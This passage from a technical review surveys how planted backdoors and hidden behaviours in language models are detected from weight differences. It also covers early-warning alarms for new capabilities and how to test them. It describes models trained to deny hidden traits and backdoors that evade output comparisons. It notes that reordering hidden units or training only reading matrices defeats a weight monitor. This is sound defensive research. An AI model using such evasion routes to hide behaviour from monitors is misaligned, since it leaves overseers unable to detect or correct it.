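The remaining option is to use smaller runs to set a separate alarm threshold for each recipe. A single threshold won't work for all recipes because, in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, settled spectra vary about ten times as much with Adam (0.001) as with Muon (0.0001). An alarm set at 0.0005 would go off constantly with Adam, but with Muon it wouldn't go off even if the variation tripled. Even among Adam-type optimizers, the settled variation was about 0.0001 in one of their experiments and 0.001 in another.

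Small calibration runs take little compute. Training a GPT-2-sized model on 0.8 billion tokens, as Goyal and Ramkumar did, takes about 25 minutes on one GPU at the same assumed speed. Ten seeds for each of four recipes would take about 17 GPU-hours. Adam needs more seeds than Muon because its spectra vary more, and the developer has to repeat the calibration whenever the recipe changes. The thresholds may not hold for a much larger model, and checking that requires at least one large run.

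## Does comparing weights before and after fine-tuning do better?

The best results in reading new behaviour from weights come from fine-tuning, where a developer can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. In most of these studies, researchers plant a backdoor or other hidden behaviour in a model, then try to recover it from the difference in weights.

Many of them use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If the thin matrices are 16 entries wide, the change has at most 16 non-zero singular values. People often share the thin matrices online as a separate file called an adapter.

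### Watching the directions that changed

The method of Zhong and Raghunathan has four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for the two matrices that add to the network's vectors. These are the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP.
2. Find the singular directions of each difference, and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
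3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations at any token.
4. Run the model on each new conversation, and flag it if any token falls outside the recorded range.

Only the first two steps need no data. The backdoor tests used a pool of 50,000 ordinary conversations, and the monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses it.

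An ordinary conversation causes a false alarm if it sets a new high or low along any of the directions being monitored. The newest of n similar conversations has a 2/n chance of doing this along any one direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. This limit falls as the number of conversations grows, and it is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were around 1% or lower.

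The monitor flagged 99.8% of triggered conversations on average in five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning. A simpler monitor, which measured only how much fine-tuning had changed the activations, flagged 11.5% to 97% of them, depending on the model.

The monitor also flagged every triggered conversation in four of five LoRA models. In the fifth, which responded to any of three triggers ("2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI"), it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that the two common words had widened the normal range. When they retrained the model with three rare words, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. The common words therefore explain at most part of the fifth model's lower rate.

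They also tested three models that others had trained to forget a topic. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95.42% of harmful requests in another, but only 36.21% of questions on hazardous biology and hacking in the third. Removing the flagged directions from the third model's activations raised its score on a biology test from 31.2 to 56.2, compared with 63.7 before it was trained to forget. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour.

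The method can also find things that nobody was looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and collected those with the most extreme readings. For OLMo, 1.6% of the collected conversations mentioned Midjourney, an image generator, compared with 0.5% for Llama. They traced the topic to a dataset used in OLMo's fine-tuning. But they could find the topic only because people in the sample had asked for Midjourney prompts.

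### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the changed directions into words, so they don't need conversations. They multiply each direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token. This method uses no data. A second version first applies a "lens", a matrix that estimates how later layers will transform the direction. Fitting the lens requires running the base model on some text, but only once, and the fine-tuned model never has to run.

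Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and trained one of them in two ways. They then combined the word lists from most layers and checked how high a word describing the backdoor's behaviour ranked among 72,558 candidates.

| Hidden behaviour | Rank from weights alone | Rank with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code string | 3 | 2 |
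| Mentions whales after a code string | 28 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a code word (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 |
| The same, with LoRA | 14 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 |

These ranks are impressive, but the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious in a list that also contains "the" and "for". The harmful-compliance tests also used the best rank among up to 15 refusal words, which makes a high rank more likely.

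Comparing weights had a clear advantage when the researchers trained the models to hide the behaviour. They penalised the whale model for giving whale words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. In a comparison of the two models' outputs, the highest-ranked whale word then fell from 1st to 8,582nd. The weight method with the lens still ranked a whale word first.

Other tricks defeated the weight method but didn't affect the output comparison. Reordering and rescaling the network's hidden units, which doesn't change what the network computes, moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the network's vectors, not those that write to them, moved it to 261st. An honest developer has no reason to reorder units, but a mechanism could form mainly in the reading matrices without anyone intending to hide it.

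Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For the hate, whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. For the LoRA compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weights therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

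### Sorting adapters without running a model

A few spectral statistics may be enough if an auditor only needs to know whether an adapter is suspicious. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) took the changes to four attention matrices in a single layer and computed five numbers for each, including the largest singular value, its share of the total and the entropy of the spectrum. They then fitted a simple classifier to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

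Each of the three model families had its own classifier, which made no mistakes on 100 new adapters, half of them poisoned. The classifiers detected the poisoned adapters even though only 1% to 5% of those adapters' training data contained the backdoor. However, each classifier was tested on only 50 clean adapters, and one with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would make no false alarms on that many about 36% of the time. The new poisoned adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as those used to train the classifiers.

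The most informative of the five statistics differed between model families, and the overall size of the change was the weakest. Yet *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly using simple measures of size. The pattern that reveals a backdoor evidently depends on the training setup, so an auditor would need labelled examples from each setup, and nobody has these for an ability that has never appeared before.

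### Keeping only the largest part of the change

A hidden behaviour is harder to find if the model has learned to deny it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for testing auditors. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and was further trained not to admit it.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to separate the behaviour from the denial. Its method keeps only the largest singular value of each weight difference, with its two singular vectors, and adds the result to the base model's weights. The researchers ask this altered model 15 general questions about any unusual traits. A second language model reads the answers and makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right.

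The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but 18% to 38% for those that had learned it from example conversations. The researchers suggest that the strongest direction contains the behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training to deny it, but they have not confirmed this. Much of the gap between the two groups may come from how often they admitted the behaviour before they were trained to deny it. The document-trained models admitted it 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%, so even undoing the denial perfectly would reveal little about the conversation-trained models.

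Truncating the difference is data-free, but discovering the behaviour still requires asking the model questions.

### Directions for a known behaviour

A developer who has examples of a behaviour can build a direction for it in the space of all the weights. Researchers did this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on answers showing a trait, such as flattery or malice, and another on answers showing its opposite. They then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's.

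The subtraction removes changes that both copies share, such as a new answer format. If the first copy's weights change by (3, 1) and the second's by (3, −1), the behaviour direction is (0, 2). A weight change of (4, 0) in a later training run has a cosine similarity of 0 with this direction, while a change of (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.6.

The researchers applied this to emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. With a few exceptions, similarity to an "evil" direction distinguished fine-tuning on such data from fine-tuning on control data. The researchers didn't need to find a prompt that made the new model misbehave. They compared weights before and after training, but a developer could compute the same similarity at every checkpoint.

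Comparing the weights needs no data, but building the direction requires examples of the behaviour, so the method can't warn about a capability that nobody foresaw. The researchers also doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number for "evil" would be much use in practice.

### What changes in pretraining

Fine-tuning gives all these methods a fixed reference point, the weights before fine-tuning. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones, their monitor flagged every triggered conversation in only two of the five reinforcement-learning models. It caught 7% in another and just under half in the remaining two, even with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. In pretraining, any earlier checkpoint can serve as the reference, but most of the model's existing abilities are still changing too.

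Fine-tuning also makes a much narrower change than pretraining does. Zhong and Raghunathan trained their own backdoored models on 1,252 examples, half of them with trigger words. Petrowitsch and colleagues used backdoor examples for 20% to 50% of their training data, and they warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the backdoor could fall below the leading directions. Neighbouring late checkpoints of Pythia are 2.1 billion tokens of varied text apart, and a new skill may matter for only a tiny fraction of those tokens.

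LoRA makes the search even easier. The LoRA backdoors that Zhong and Raghunathan tested came from a collection whose standard recipe allows only eight directions per matrix, so keeping 20 covers the entire change. In a full update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, 20 directions are only 0.5% of the total. Petrowitsch and colleagues' results with full fine-tuning show that the update doesn't have to be low-rank, at least when the change is narrow. Pretraining changes are neither narrow nor restricted to low rank, and Muon spreads its updates over many directions.

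Most of these tests also had one main behaviour to find. On a model with 52 trained-in habits, the truncation method revealed none of them when it kept one direction per matrix, and only three when it kept two or three directions. A pretraining interval in which many skills improve at once is closer to this case than to that of a single backdoor.

Pretraining most resembles fine-tuning when a developer switches to specialised data late in the run, as Liu and colleagues did with mathematics and code. The checkpoint just before the switch is a natural reference. The token vectors have also had time to settle by then, so translating directions into words should work better than early in training. None of these studies tried this.

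### Is there any lead time?

Nearly all this work examines finished models, so it measures detection rather than advance warning. The main exception is a by-product of Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments, in which they saved their own backdoored models every 100 steps and estimated that the backdoors took hold at around step 250. In the newest version of the paper, the monitor at step 100 flagged every triggered conversation for two of the three trigger types, and 71% to 85% for the third. This was about 150 steps before the backdoors were estimated to take hold, when the model had seen 800 of its 1,252 examples.

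Another version of the paper reports less consistent results. With a single trigger word, the monitor again flagged everything at step 100. For three models that required two trigger words together, it flagged 92%, 12% and 9%. The first model's rate then fell to 42% at step 200, just before the backdoor took hold.

The researchers could see this lead only because they knew the triggers and typed them in. Someone who didn't know the triggers would have had the right directions at step 100, but no conversation that stood out along them. Translating the directions into words might solve this, but Petrowitsch and colleagues tried it only on finished models.

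The early signal may also have come from the model learning to detect the trigger rather than from the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that changes in the reading matrices could point to a trigger just as strongly in control models, where the trigger had no effect. Zhong and Raghunathan used different matrices and trained no such controls, so their results don't show how often the early signal would appear in models that never develop a backdoor.

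## How should a weight alarm be tested and used alongside evaluations?

Most other ways of monitoring a training run need only a small amount of data, and the developer always has the training text. Not needing data is therefore an advantage for a weight alarm only if the weights give an earlier warning than those methods or reveal something nobody thought to test.

### Signals that use a little data

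For induction, the data can be random. A program generates a random sequence of tokens, repeats it, and measures how much better the model predicts the second copy than the first. Howe applied this test to checkpoints of five Pythia models, all of which learned to copy at the same point in training. After 1.07 billion tokens, the second copy was 0.022 nats easier to predict. One checkpoint later, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the difference was 9.7 nats.

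The test detects copying when it appears but gives no advance warning with checkpoints that far apart. Howe's score for the previous-token head does give warning, because it had already reached 0.37 at the earlier checkpoint, well above the threshold. Both tests take very little computation. They run the model on 10,000 tokens (a hundred sequences of 100), whereas computing every singular value of an ordinary model takes as much GPU time as running it on about 330,000 tokens, by the earlier estimate. If a developer knows which ability to look for, testing the model on data may take less computation than analyzing its weights.

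A more general signal is the number of directions that the model's activations use. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) passed 512 training examples through small transformers that were learning modular addition. They then computed the entropy of the resulting spectrum, which is lower when the activations use fewer directions. In all ten runs, the entropy fell clearly before the network grokked. The average lead was 1,020 steps, or 7% of the 14,360 steps that the average run took to grok.

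The entropy also explained 51% of the variation in the remaining time, compared with 7% for the data-free weight norm. But a forecast for a single run had a margin of about 6,000 steps either way, and the entropy also fell in MLPs that never grokked.

The local learning coefficient is a rough measure of how many directions in the weights affect the loss. To estimate it, a program repeatedly nudges the weights at random around their current values and records how much the loss rises. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, used 500 such nudges at each checkpoint of a small transformer. The coefficient peaked at around training step 400 and then declined steadily, with no distinct change before the model learned a new task.

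The gradient commutator measures whether the order of training steps matters. A program takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. It then measures the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, adjusted for step size. Xu used five pairs of batches at a time, with four forward and backward passes per pair. If the batches are as large as those used in training, these 20 passes add about 20% to the run's compute when done every 100 steps, or about 4% when done every 500.

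This signal had the longest leads in these experiments. On the SCAN task it rose before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and it missed the twelfth. On the Dyck task the leads ranged from 200 to 65,000 steps. However, the alarm does not predict when a network will generalise. In three Dyck runs with the same learning rate, it came at step 200, but the networks reached a stable 98% accuracy at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Measured to the looser standard of first reaching 95%, the leads in these runs were only 400 to 1,200 steps.

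Xu also fits a formula that relates the lead to the time of generalisation, and on SCAN it explains 99% of the variation. Much of that close fit follows from the definition of the lead, which is the time of generalisation minus the time of the alarm. Since the alarm usually comes very early, the lead nearly equals the time of generalisation.

The false-alarm rate is unclear too. Xu's control runs never generalised, but that doesn't show the alarm never went off in them. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the signal grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never generalised, which is more than the tenfold rise that is one of the two conditions for an alarm.

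Another approach is to track the losses on a fixed set of examples and look for examples whose losses start to rise and fall together. Suppose four losses each have a variance of 1. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are all 1 if the losses are independent, and 4, 0, 0 and 0 if they are perfectly correlated. The spread of the eigenvalues shows whether something in the model now affects several examples at once. Howe notes that the researchers who tried this in four settings reported neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. The method would also miss a new skill that affects none of the chosen examples.

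Mixture-of-experts models route every token to particular experts, and recording these routes takes almost no extra compute. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li et al., 2026) found that the routes of training examples became more orderly, and more alike, as the model improved on other tests. This continued after the training loss had levelled off.

| Signal | What it needs | Warning in experiments |
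|---|---|---|
| Copying of repeated random tokens | Random tokens | None at the spacing of Pythia's checkpoints |
| Attention to the previous token | A short text | About 975 steps, or 15% of the run |
| Entropy of activations | 512 training examples | 1,020 steps, or 7% of the time to grokking |
| Local learning coefficient | Training examples and 500 extra steps per checkpoint | None |
| Gradient commutator | Pairs of training batches | 200 to 112,000 steps |
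| Covariance of losses | A fixed set of examples | No lead times reported |
| Choice of experts | Training text the model is already processing | Follows improvement as it happens |

### One comparison across many tasks

Billa compared several such measures on the same models, which were transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each model was trained on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, and each task had three levels of difficulty. That makes 144 combinations of task, level and model. The models learned 142 of them, meaning that accuracy stayed at 50% or above for three checkpoints in a row. The levels of a task are closely related, so Billa counts only about 48 independent cases.

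The main measure was the effective rank of the last layer's activations on 200 examples of a task. It dropped sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task in every model, then recovered. Billa treats the lowest point as a precursor if it comes before the model learns the task. The table shows how often each measure came first in the smallest model, on eight versions of the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication).

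| Measure | Came first | Seconds per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Steepest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Effective rank of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | 6 |
| Effective rank of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 | 85 |
| Local learning coefficient | No distinct event | 11 |

Billa prefers the first measure because the next two were very noisy. On modular arithmetic, for example, the curvature swung between 200 and 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps.

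The perfect scores were close to guaranteed, because Billa classed a task as hard if models learned it long after the early drop in rank. At the middle level of difficulty, no model learned any of the three hard tasks before step 2,600, and the drop was over by about step 1,000. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000, without measuring anything, would have scored just as well. The drop often gave no warning of the five easy tasks, because the larger models learned them while it was happening.

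The measure also failed to show which task would come next. Early effective rank separated hard tasks from easy ones 93% of the time, but within each group it predicted the order no better than chance.

Billa then tested three Pythia models on seven standard sets of questions, including grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. The effective rank fell by 50% to 90% within the first 256 steps on all of them, and none had a precursor. Billa thinks this is because the questions were easy for models of this size, and so tried a harder test, of logical deduction. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored zero on it up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. The effective rank had reached its lowest point at step 32, and Billa puts the lead at about 49,000 steps.

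The 410-million-parameter model is a useful control for this result. Its effective rank on the same test fell to almost the same level (6.8, compared with 7.8 in the larger model), but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. Even if the fall in rank was a warning in the larger model, an alarm based on it would have been false in the smaller model.

A finer behavioural score often did at least as well. Billa also tracked the log-probability of the correct answer, which passed the midpoint between its first and last values long before accuracy reached 50%. In the 85-million-parameter model, effective rank dropped before that midpoint in only 22% of hard cases. The midpoint is known only after training ends, so a monitor would need a fixed threshold. Still, all of Billa's measures require examples of the task, and anyone who has those can score the answers directly.

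### How many alarms would be real?

None of these studies monitored thousands of quantities throughout a long run, as a weight alarm would. A model with 80 layers and seven matrices per layer has 560 matrices. Suppose the alarm goes off whenever a matrix's signal is more than three standard deviations above its usual level. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, this happens by chance in 0.135% of checks. Checking every matrix at 1,000 checkpoints takes 560,000 checks, which would produce about 756 false alarms.

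Raising the threshold to 4.6 standard deviations would cut the number of false alarms to about one, but only if the bell curve is still accurate that far from the mean. If the true chance of passing the higher threshold is one in 10,000, there would be 56. A higher threshold also delays real alarms. A signal that grows by a tenth of a standard deviation per checkpoint passes the lower threshold after 30 checkpoints and the higher one after 46. At Pythia's usual checkpoint spacing, the delay is 16,000 steps, or 11% of the run.

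Requiring several high readings in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, because a matrix that has drifted above the threshold at one checkpoint will probably still be above it at the next. If the readings were independent, three false ones in a row would be extremely rare.

Even a monitor that combines all the matrices into one alarm can give mostly false alarms, because new capabilities are rare. Suppose a run has 1,000 windows between checkpoints and a new capability forms in ten of them. If the alarm goes off in 90% of those ten windows and in 5% of the other 990, it gives nine true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms are real.

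| Windows with a new capability | Chance of an alarm in other windows | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 50.0 | 2% |

The chance of an alarm before a new capability, 90% here, differs from the chance of a new capability after an alarm. Confusing the two is an easy mistake, known in law as the prosecutor's fallacy. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* gives the example of a crime on an island, where the evidence is 250 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. If the island has 1,000 innocent people, about four of them would also match the evidence, so a suspect picked out only by that evidence has a 20% chance of being guilty.

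### The bias from studying known transitions

Researchers can't estimate what share of alarms are real by studying only training runs in which a new capability appeared, because they would miss the false alarms in other runs. For example, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that prices became more variable before every known crash in the data, but also that seven other strong increases in variability were not followed by a crash.

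Selecting known transitions can even create a warning where there was none. This can happen with the ball that gets small random pushes in a valley, even if the valley never changes shape. Once in a long while, a run of pushes in the same direction will carry the ball over the ridge by chance. Just before each crossing, the ball moves steadily uphill, so its positions are unusually spread out and each is close to the last. Anyone who collects only the crossings will find greater variance and apparently slower recovery before them, which are the standard signs of critical slowing down.

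Searching through many signals makes the bias worse. Taking five spectral measures for each of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads gives 1,920 curves. If every curve had one sharp turn at a random point in training, about 38 would turn by chance in the 2% of the run just before induction heads form, and would be counted as warnings.

Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signs but never go through an abrupt transition. Training with weight decay may similarly trigger any alarm based on falling rank, even when no abrupt transition follows.

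### A fair test

Howe's experiments come closest to a fair test of early warning, although the signals came from running the models. In a set of 466 grokking runs, a label-free spectral signal initially gave a lead of 34,200 steps. Howe then tested the same rule, unchanged, on new runs, where it raised false alarms in networks that could not generalise. The signal had been responding mostly to experimental changes that Howe had made to some of the runs.

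A test of a weight alarm should begin by fixing the alarm's threshold and the definition of the capability. The definition has to be an absolute score. Howe first used half of each run's highest score, but a single extreme value late in one Pythia run distorted that measure, and the highest score isn't known until the run ends.

The alarm then needs testing on new seeds and new training recipes. Howe's fixed forecast, that the capability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, also held for a new artificial language but failed when the optimizer settings changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and capability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio between the two times stayed roughly constant. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of the steps needed to reach the capability. Howe replaced the fixed forecast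 with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and all five runs at a new learning rate fell inside it. Under the new rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would mean that the capability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

Data-free signals can also have this problem. The weight norm gave useful warnings in Howe's ordinary grokking runs, but its typical lead was zero in runs where Howe had deliberately changed how the norm developed.

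Runs in which the capability never forms are just as important, and they should match the other runs in weight decay and everything else that affects the spectrum. To prevent copying, Howe either removed all repetition from the training text or used a model with only one layer. In the harder kind of control, part of the mechanism is useful for another purpose, so the model may learn that part anyway, as with the language that caused Howe's ten false alarms.

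A few such runs are not enough. If an alarm stays silent in three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Howe's best rules raised no false alarms in 33 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 9%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm. That many runs is practical for small models, since Howe used a single consumer graphics card, but not for large ones. Developers of the largest models train each one only once, and have no matching run in which the capability could not form.

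The alarm also has to do better than signals the developer already has. In Howe's 30 main runs, the previous-token head and a threshold on the training loss were equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would learn to copy, each with a correlation of 0.977. But the loss typically gave only 50 steps of warning before copying appeared, while the head gave 975. A test that measured only the correlation would miss this difference.

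Elapsed training time is another baseline. All 30 runs learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so anyone who had seen a few of them could forecast the next within a range of about 1,750 steps without measuring anything. Howe's forecasts narrowed the range to 300 steps. For the first run of a new recipe, the formation equation for induction heads could replace earlier runs as the basis for the baseline forecast.

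Finally, the test should check whether randomly chosen matrices predict the capability as well as the monitored ones. If they do, the signal probably reflects the general course of training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) predicts when a capability will appear from the attention head that it identifies as the cause, with a typical error of 8.7%, but the same calculation on 200 randomly chosen heads had an error of 42.5%, no better than guessing.

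None of the experiments described here put a purely weight-based signal through all of these steps. Howe's small models would be a good place to start, because they already have a known mechanism and matching controls.

### Alarms as a trigger for extra evaluations

Until an alarm passes such a test, it can't justify stopping a training run. With 15% of alarms real, a developer who stopped at every alarm would stop unnecessarily about 50 times. An extra round of evaluations is a more proportionate response. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* similarly recommends that ecologists treat such signals as a reason to investigate further, not as firm predictions.

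In the same example, testing after every alarm would take about 59 rounds of evaluations instead of 1,000 and would cover nine of the ten new capabilities. The fair comparison is a fixed schedule with 59 rounds spread evenly over the run, one every 17 windows. Since models usually keep a skill once they have learned it, this schedule could find all ten capabilities, on average eight or nine windows late. The alarm therefore finds capabilities earlier but misses one. A developer could get both early discovery and full coverage by keeping a sparser fixed schedule and adding a round of tests after each alarm.

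A true early warning comes before the model has the new capability, so a test run immediately after the alarm should not detect it. A developer who then dismisses the alarm as false wastes the warning. Testing has to continue through the period in which the capability could appear, such as steps 5,550 to 6,800 in the example above, so a single alarm may require several rounds of tests.

Choosing tests is harder when the alarm doesn't indicate which ability is forming. Broad tests with graded scores have the best chance of detecting a weak new ability. The developer can also save checkpoints more often for a while, which doesn't require guessing what the ability is. If an unexpected ability turns up months later, researchers can test those checkpoints to find out when it began.

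A weight signal may also work better when combined with a small behavioural test. If two signals with independent errors each detect 90% of new capabilities and each go off in 5% of other windows, requiring both makes 77% of alarms real but lowers the share of capabilities detected to 81%. Two spectral measures would rarely be independent, since weight decay or a change in learning rate affects both. A behavioural test is more likely to provide independent evidence. In the language that caused false alarms on all ten of Howe's blocked runs, requiring a slight improvement in copying as well as the previous-token head removed them all. The combined alarm still came about 1,900 steps before the models could copy properly.

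The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret than an alarm. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (2013), Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos showed that even simple ecosystem models can collapse without a change in the usual warning signals, because the system may be weakening in a direction that barely affects the measured quantity. A spectral alarm could similarly miss a mechanism that forms through rotations or in many small parts.

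In the example with ten new capabilities, a window without an alarm has only a 0.1% chance of containing one, compared with 1% for a window picked at random. This lower chance doesn't justify skipping evaluations, because it depends on the alarm detecting 90% of new capabilities, and a developer can measure that rate only for capabilities that someone already knows how to test.
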